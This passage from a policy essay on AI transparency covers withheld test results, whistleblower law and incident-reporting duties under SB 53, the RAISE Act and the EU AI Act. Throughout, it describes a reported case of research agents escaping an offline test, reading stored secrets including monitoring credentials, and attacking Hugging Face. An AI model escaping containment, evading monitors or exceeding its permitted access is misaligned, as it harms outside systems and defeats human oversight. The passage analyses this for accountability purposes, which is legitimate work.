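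Readers pointed out a more innocent explanation. Pro was probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that ran it several times and chose the best answer. If OpenAI had shown that Thinking was safe, it might reasonably think Pro was covered too. But OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology, because the extra computation could improve its results. It may have done the same with GPT-5.4 Pro and not published the results, or decided the tests were unnecessary. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post but still thought companies should publish tests of the most capable version they sell.

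They had discovered the gap by accident when they ran a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version, spent $6,000, and noticed that the score was unusually high. Outsiders can therefore learn some of what a company doesn't publish by testing the model themselves, but only after its release. The two proposed that a small team test every major release that lacks a proper system card.

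European rules require companies to publish summaries of their training data, but outsiders can't always tell why a summary is missing. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might not have needed a second summary if Sol was built on Luna, but outsiders didn't know whether it was. The lab also found that none of the published summaries mentioned the data sources companies were being sued over. The lawsuits probably explain that omission.

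### Statements that nobody can check

Unravelling also requires published claims to be verifiable. If a company with a score of 2 can call itself "very safe", a company with a score of 9 gains nothing by saying the same.

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

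Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a measure or would take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. They set limits at "severe" risk without explaining how to measure it. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept such a policy. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why, which made it hard to tell whether they had good reason to. These scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

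Test results can be hard to check too. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many evaluations but often left out the details others would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

A company could publish all its alignment test scores and still leave outsiders unsure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure this. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

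*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes an Anthropic report from September 2026 on threats the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such reports of misuse help governments and other AI companies spot similar threats. They also show the company catching wrongdoers, so it has less reason to hide these reports than to hide evidence that its own staff ignored a warning.

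### Industries that knew first

Critics often compare AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, which hid evidence of their products' harm from the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how tobacco companies campaigned to undermine findings that smoking was harmful, even as their own research confirmed them. One executive described doubt as "our product". In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty, while privately funding research that strengthened the evidence linking smoking to disease. They also supported research organisations that would call for more studies.

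The campaign helped delay and weaken regulation. In 1966 the US government made companies print a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits later exposed much of what they had known, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

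Oil companies had early warnings about climate change. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. By 1980 an engineer had told a secret industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that briefing, the institute published a booklet that promoted more fossil fuel use and played down the risks.

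Exxon's scientists also made projections of global warming. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared these with the temperatures that followed and reported in 2023 that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. In public, Exxon called such projections uncertain or speculative. The California report shortens the 2023 finding to "63%-83% accuracy", which a reader could mistake for how close each projection came.

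The tobacco and oil industries were not far ahead of independent science. Researchers had published strong evidence on smoking and lung cancer by the early 1950s, and Exxon's projections of global warming agreed with those of academics. The companies mainly hid that their own experts thought the outside scientists were right. They had reason to hide this, because people are more likely to doubt a finding if the companies involved appear to dispute it.

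*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways a company can keep people from understanding a risk. The table pairs each with an older case and a possible parallel in AI.

| Practice | Tobacco or oil | Possible parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research people do, and how | Tobacco companies supported organisations that would call for more studies | Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing use midway through METR's assessment |
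| Controlling who sees the results | An oil industry task force kept a warning about economic growth secret | OpenAI took about three months to disclose that its staff had seen agents on the internet without permission |
| Shaping how far people trust the evidence | The American Petroleum Institute's booklet misrepresented scientists' views | Google told staff that a paper criticising language models fell below its standards, which Gebru and members of the team disputed |
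| Avoiding or limiting acknowledgement of a risk | Exxon publicly dismissed projections like its own | Anthropic left its doubts about the pace of its research out of a public risk report |

The AI cases are weaker evidence than the historical ones. None shows a company denying a danger that its own research had established, and each could have an innocent explanation.

Not testing is the hardest practice to detect, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result to hide. If outsiders punish companies for withholding results, companies may respond by not testing. For example, until OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack, it could truthfully have said it knew of no rise in cheating.

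Ezell and Bucknall offer seven kinds of remedy, two of which correspond to numbers in the worked example. Requiring companies to run experiments would make testing more likely, and limiting confidentiality would increase the share of results they publish. The table of probabilities suggests that the two work best together. Raising the chance of testing from 70 to 100 percent adds only 5 or 6 percentage points to what outsiders can infer from silence if companies still withhold half their good results, but 55 points if they publish them all.

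### How AI differs from tobacco and oil

Unlike the tobacco and oil companies, which denied the danger, the heads of AI companies talk about it publicly. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so a secret memo admitting that AI could kill everyone would repeat what executives have already said in public. The California report says explicitly that it is not suggesting AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, and it notes that many AI companies have called for transparency.

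However, a company can warn about a danger in general while keeping the particulars secret. When Amodei says that advanced AI is dangerous, the warning applies to OpenAI's and Google's models as much as to Anthropic's, so it gives customers no reason to switch to them. Publishing an internal report that one Anthropic model had deceived its testers could give them a reason. A cigarette company could likewise have admitted that smoking was deadly while hiding evidence that its own brand was the worst. Public warnings are therefore good evidence that AI companies are not denying the danger in general, but weak evidence that they disclose what they know about their own models.

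The harm in question also has not happened yet. Doctors could count lung cancer deaths by the 1950s, but nobody has lost control of a superintelligence. Oil is a closer comparison, since most of the damage Exxon's scientists projected was still decades away. But they could calculate future warming from well-understood physics and later check their projections against measured temperatures. No AI company is known to have a comparable method for calculating the chance of losing control. A company's files could contain alarming incidents and test results, along with informed guesses about what those mean for much more capable systems.

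In another respect, AI companies have a greater advantage than tobacco and oil companies had, because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it. Doctors could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere themselves, so the public could eventually learn the truth even while the companies denied it. If an unreleased model did something that changed the best estimate of the danger, independent scientists might have no way to discover it, and the public would have to hear about it from the company or someone who worked there.

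## Can employees tell the public what they know?

People who work at AI companies can legally give some warnings to a government, but most have little protection if they warn the public. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could also lose a lot of money for criticising it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. So if a former employee didn't criticise OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether they had no complaints or were keeping quiet to protect their equity.

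Altman apologised in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then obtained company documents with signatures from Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. One letter, signed by Kwon, gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose any vested units. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's report that Kwon had told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

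Executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court in 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and made the statement to support a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

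OpenAI changed course within a week of the first article. On May 23 it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Those it released could now criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, but they still had to keep its secrets.

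### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days later, on June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they said that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about risk. Six of the thirteen were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

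1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned
2. to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
3. to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

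The fourth request, which went furthest, was that people be free to go public until an adequate anonymous channel existed. The signatories accepted that once there was one, people should try it first.

They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was a poor fit for AI, because it focuses on illegal acts such as fraud. It could be legal for a company to train a model it may be unable to control, and the company might then be free to fire a researcher who reported it.

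In a piece titled *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, called it baffling that people who feared for society had written about contracts and had not set out the dangers in detail. Hammond thought they should speak up, since such clever people would always find other work. Speaking up is harder for someone with millions of dollars at stake, but Hammond was right that readers learned almost nothing about what the signatories had seen.

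Three months later, on September 17, 2024, one of them, William Saunders, gave a US Senate subcommittee a more specific account of his three years at OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) described long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing models ahead of testing them rigorously. He added that the team responsible for controlling future systems had broken up after its leaders struggled to get the resources they needed.

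The security gaps are a good example of what the letter was about. Outsiders could not have seen them, they mattered to anyone worried about theft by a foreign government, and they were not obviously illegal. But Saunders gave no dates or documents, and much of the rest of his testimony was opinion, such as his view that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He asked Congress to give insiders a clear point of contact and legal protection.

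### What the law protects now

California now protects some warnings about legal but dangerous work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and added to the state's general whistleblower law. The table compares both laws with the European Union's rules and a bill in the US Congress.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
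|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, or someone at the company with authority to act | A lawsuit, and fines of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53's addition | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit, with legal fees if the employee wins, and court orders to stop the retaliation |
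| EU rules | Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, due to cover AI Act reports from August 2, 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | People who develop or deploy AI | Security vulnerabilities and other AI violations | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | The job back, plus double back pay |

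SB 53 gives employees an advantage in court if they are fired after making a report. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge deciding whether to block the dismissal while the case is pending must also consider whether it would frighten other employees into silence.

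The fine is a much weaker deterrent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts the $10,000 maximum with the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer under the law. A company with that revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Damages from a lawsuit could cost it far more than the fine.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An employee who thinks a model might kill 30 people would have to identify a violation of some law in order to report the risk.

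An OpenAI employee who saw agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026 could have reported it as a catastrophic risk only if their job involved handling such incidents and they had reasonable grounds to expect something far worse than the break-in at Hugging Face turned out to be. It might have been easier to argue that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework. SB 53 makes that a violation for large developers, so any employee could have reported it.

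SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out many people who might see a danger. AI companies often hire contractors to test models, but legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the law does not expressly protect conversations like the ones with METR that Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had objected to. Even a report to a listed recipient may achieve little. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger that breaks no law.

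European law gives more protection to employees who speak publicly. According to OpenAI's staff policy (2026), EU rules may protect someone who goes to the press after their employer or an authority has failed to act in time. They may also protect someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence.

The EU also has a dedicated channel for AI, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people who work with AI developers send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission launched it in November 2025, more than eight months before legal protection was due to start, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Someone in San Francisco can perhaps use the inbox, but European law probably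 couldn't get their job back if they were fired for it.

The federal bill would fill some of these gaps for Americans outside California. MeriTalk reported that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It went to a Senate committee the same month and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

### What the companies promise

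In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, which it expanded in January 2026. Staff, including contractors, can raise concerns anonymously and can go to an outside authority without telling the company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, judged it the most comprehensive policy that any of these companies had published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). But the policy omitted some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report, and AIWI doubted that an employee could enforce the policy's promises in court.

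Other companies have published less. In answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic has since released one for reporting breaches of its own safety policy. By late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

OpenAI handles a safety concern differently from an accusation of misconduct. Its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The two employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had already reached top executives, so this process might have added little. The public learned of their complaint because reporters saw the emails. OpenAI's policy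 lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Reporting internally therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though the figure doesn't show that it is riskier than going outside the company, since most people probably tell their employer first.

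### A lawsuit against xAI

On June 9, 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation. Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). This account rests on Kim's allegations, and he now runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the same subject.

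Kim was fired before SB 53 took effect, so his case does not test the new protections. In the complaint, he argues that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He probably described a safety problem as lawbreaking because California's general law protects reports of lawbreaking. Under SB 53, an engineer in a covered job could argue directly that the work was dangerous.

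No retaliation case under SB 53's new protections is publicly known. Employees may have sent reports under the law without the public knowing, because those reports are exempt from California's public records law.

### What one employee can show

A single employee may not know enough to recognise a danger. An OpenAI employee who reported only the first sighting of the agents' message board, in May 2026, would have described an AI leaving notes on a shared computer system, which might have sounded trivial.

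Anonymity protects the employee but makes the account harder to judge. Readers of Axios' November report on unreleased models, for example, couldn't tell which of its unnamed sources had run the tests and which had heard about them from colleagues. Saunders and Coxon used their names, so senators could question Saunders and reporters could ask Coxon what he had seen at Anthropic. Both had also left their jobs. An anonymous report inside a company may not stay anonymous, since SB 53 does not explicitly stop the company from trying to identify who made it.

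Trade secrets limit what even a named employee can reveal. In a statement published with its policy, OpenAI says that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from disclosing trade secrets, except in legally protected reports. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted some limit of this kind. But a warning may depend on details of a training method to be convincing, as did much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Employees can therefore publish their opinions about extinction far more safely than the internal results that led to those opinions.

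Companies have also cited trade secrets to oppose new whistleblower protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contained such protections, according to The Information, although Anthropic supported SB 53. That law requires California officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before they pass an employee's report to legislators or other agencies. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of employees' reports, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

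## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Disclosure laws make companies responsible for reporting dangers, so that reporting depends less on an employee's courage. California, New York and the European Union have such laws for developers of the most powerful models. Companies must publish some safety information, but their accident reports go to officials, who mostly keep them confidential. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

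### Three sets of rules

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of SB 53 word for word.

In Europe, the AI Act sets out companies' duties, and a voluntary code of practice adds details such as deadlines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from a very capable model.

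| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk |
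| What the company must publish | Basic facts about each new model. Large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | The same | A summary of the training data |
| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports, and large developers' summaries of the risks of internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports, and reports on models under the code, to the Commission's AI Office |
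| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay". The code allows 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches and up to 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

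Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the maximum European fine, which is by far the largest for a big company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe for failing to report an incident, but at most $1 million in California.

Both state laws apply to a model based on the computing power used to train it, so a company can't avoid them just by keeping the model to itself. But a company counts as a large developer only if its revenue is above a threshold. A start-up that raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence and sold nothing until it succeeded would not qualify, unless it belonged to a corporate group with enough revenue. It would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries about internal use. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the fines in both laws apply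 only to large developers.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, companies may redact what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later see what was withheld from the public.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That exception would probably protect Anthropic's August 2026 public statement about the pace of its research, which matched the company's best estimate.

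### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The RAISE Act was not, but it uses the same definition of a "critical safety incident", as does a similar Illinois law. An event must fit one of four descriptions:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
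- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in a commentary that three of the four require actual harm. No one is known to have been hurt in the attack, and nothing suggests that the damage came close to the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so only the fourth, deception, could apply.

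The agents' behaviour arguably qualified. They got online when they were supposed to be offline and took over a shared system. Constantin reports that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm in June.

OpenAI could answer that breaking into a system is different from deceiving its owner, especially as the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. It could add that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test designed to make models hack. I find the second argument weaker, because the test was meant to provoke attacks on its own targets, not on OpenAI's monitoring. Whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and LawAI thinks the answer "seems far from clear". A company that wanted to stay silent would therefore have a respectable argument.

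The deadline is just as uncertain, because it depends on when OpenAI knew enough. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one did, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal decision. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts when one team has seen something the company's leaders have not.

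The table shows when a report would have been due, counting from each of three possible starting dates, if the events qualified. For Europe, it uses the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

| What OpenAI knew | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff traced an alert to agents using a message board | July 12 | June 30 | July 2 |
| July 5: responders found that agents had taken over a shared system | July 20 | July 8 | July 10 |
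| July 20: staff connected their agents to Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 | July 25 |

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. If the June or early July events had counted, New York's deadline, but not California's, would have required a report to officials before the break-in began. But these events were less likely to count than the attack itself, since they had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. Only the description involving deception could have covered them. If the deadlines ran from July 20, the laws would have made no difference to the public, because OpenAI announced its role the next day.

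### Would the public have seen a report?

A report to California or New York would have stayed confidential, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California may share these reports with legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may first redact what companies call trade secrets.

The public gets an annual summary of incidents with the names removed. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's will follow a year later, under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). Readers could easily recognise an attack as well known as the one on Hugging Face, but for a lesser-known incident they might not learn which company was involved or whether it had happened before.

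California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense while a security hole is still open, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the company's name a year after the fix.

Outsiders can also file reports. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it could have reported it to California, although it did not yet know whose model was responsible. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

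### Does European law reach an unreleased model?

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a company puts a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, traces this limit to three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A company that only uses a model internally may therefore have no duty to report what it does.

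cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points to a separate exemption, in Article 2(8), for research, testing and development before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI had not set out to run a real-world test, but Hugging Face's servers were certainly real.

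OpenAI's other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, which makes it easier to argue that the reporting duty applied, at least to Sol's part. If the research prototype had acted alone, the case for required reporting would have depended much more on the unsettled question about escaped models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack.

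Even for a released model, a company has to report an incident only if it is serious. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) examines the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with their own pages. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account showed a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but did not say when the report had arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under.

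The code makes such caution easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

Hennis also finds that under the code, companies do not have to report near misses, as they do serious incidents. A near miss can still oblige a company to reassess its safety framework if it suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI's discovery in June that agents were using a message board looks like a near miss. If it was, the code could have required OpenAI to rethink its precautions, but not to tell anyone in Brussels. Rethinking them might have been enough to prevent the attack, but nobody outside the company would have known whether OpenAI had done so.

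### Models that only the company uses

California and New York require a company to publish its risk assessments when it "deploys" a model, which both laws define as making the model available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic's staff could therefore use Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks in early 2026 before the law required the company to publish anything about that model. The requirement would never have applied to OpenAI's research prototype.

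SB 53 addresses internal deployment in two other ways. First, a large developer's published framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its own use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its precautions before using a model extensively inside the company. Second, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York's version is slightly stricter, because the state's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

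These summaries are confidential, and SB 53 does not list what they must contain, so a company could describe its assessments in a paragraph or in fifty pages. A model could also come into heavy use and be replaced by a better one within six weeks, between two quarterly summaries.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions to fill in the missing contents. It covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important computer systems, even if customers can also use them. The questions are about what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who makes the decisions. They include how long models work without human direction and how many employees have access to them.

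Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four questions that they think would be useful and fairly cheap to answer:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees some?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

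An honest answer to the first question in the spring of 2026 could have exposed OpenAI's weak monitoring of its research runs. Outsiders could have learned about Mythos Preview sooner from an answer to the second.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to answer questions whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Companies would publish an outline of their answers and give the details to regulators and evaluators. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to putting the answers in system cards, which might leave out work unrelated to the model being released.

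### Security, secrets and cost

Companies can reasonably object to this kind of disclosure on security grounds, because a detailed description of how they monitor their models could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid being caught. Charnock and colleagues respond that a company can usually safely describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour. They propose that companies send details of the specific safeguards that catch violations to regulators and evaluators through secure channels, which auditors in other industries already use.

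Sharing the details can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then repair.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because the amount of computing power a company gives its internal models may reveal its research strategy, or that it is training something new. Charnock and colleagues suggest rounded or relative figures, a short delay before publication, and confidentiality agreements for the rest. They concede that news of a rival's growing internal effort could make other companies race harder, and they would keep such figures out of public reports if necessary.

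Confidential sharing works only if companies agree to it, as Anthropic did with METR but not with the UK parliamentary committee.

Some objections to disclosure are about embarrassment. A company may not want to admit that its models work for days without supervision, and if it must publish what it finds, it may not search as hard. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality cannot remove this fear, since a regulator might still dislike what it reads. They argue that companies benefit from finding problems early and have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. I think this is too optimistic, because a record deters lying only if somebody can check it, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't.

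They did not calculate how much staff and time the reporting would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. After that, the company could reuse test results and the summaries it already prepares for California. A proposal they cite would also let a company mostly reaffirm its previous report when little had changed. The work seems manageable for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though they might rush their reports if they had to file them often.

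### When officials demand answers

Officials also have powers that don't depend on a company judging an incident serious enough to report. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

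Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company has stronger grounds to complain about the cost of an investigation than about the cost of a quarterly summary, because an investigation has no fixed size and executives have to prepare for questions they did not choose.

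The FTC's demands for information are useful because an investigator can ask what staff knew in May 2026, even if no law required them to report it at the time. But the investigator has to know roughly what to ask about, and no regulator is known to have heard of the message board at OpenAI that month. The answers also don't automatically become public. And because the FTC focuses on consumers, it may be less interested in a danger from a model that no consumer can use.

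Huxiu reports that the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers by late August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The office asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

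On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. If they do, the Commission may have to decide whether its rules cover a model its developer never released.

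## Can auditors and government evaluators see what the public cannot?

A company that cannot safely publish its evidence can show it to an outsider the public trusts, who then reports a conclusion. Large companies already do this with their accounts. An accounting firm examines invoices that shareholders never see and reports whether the published figures are fair. In 2026 some AI companies began giving outside evaluators much deeper access. Most of this access still depends on the companies' consent, and people who do this work disagree about whether there is anything definite to audit yet.

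### Four levels of assurance

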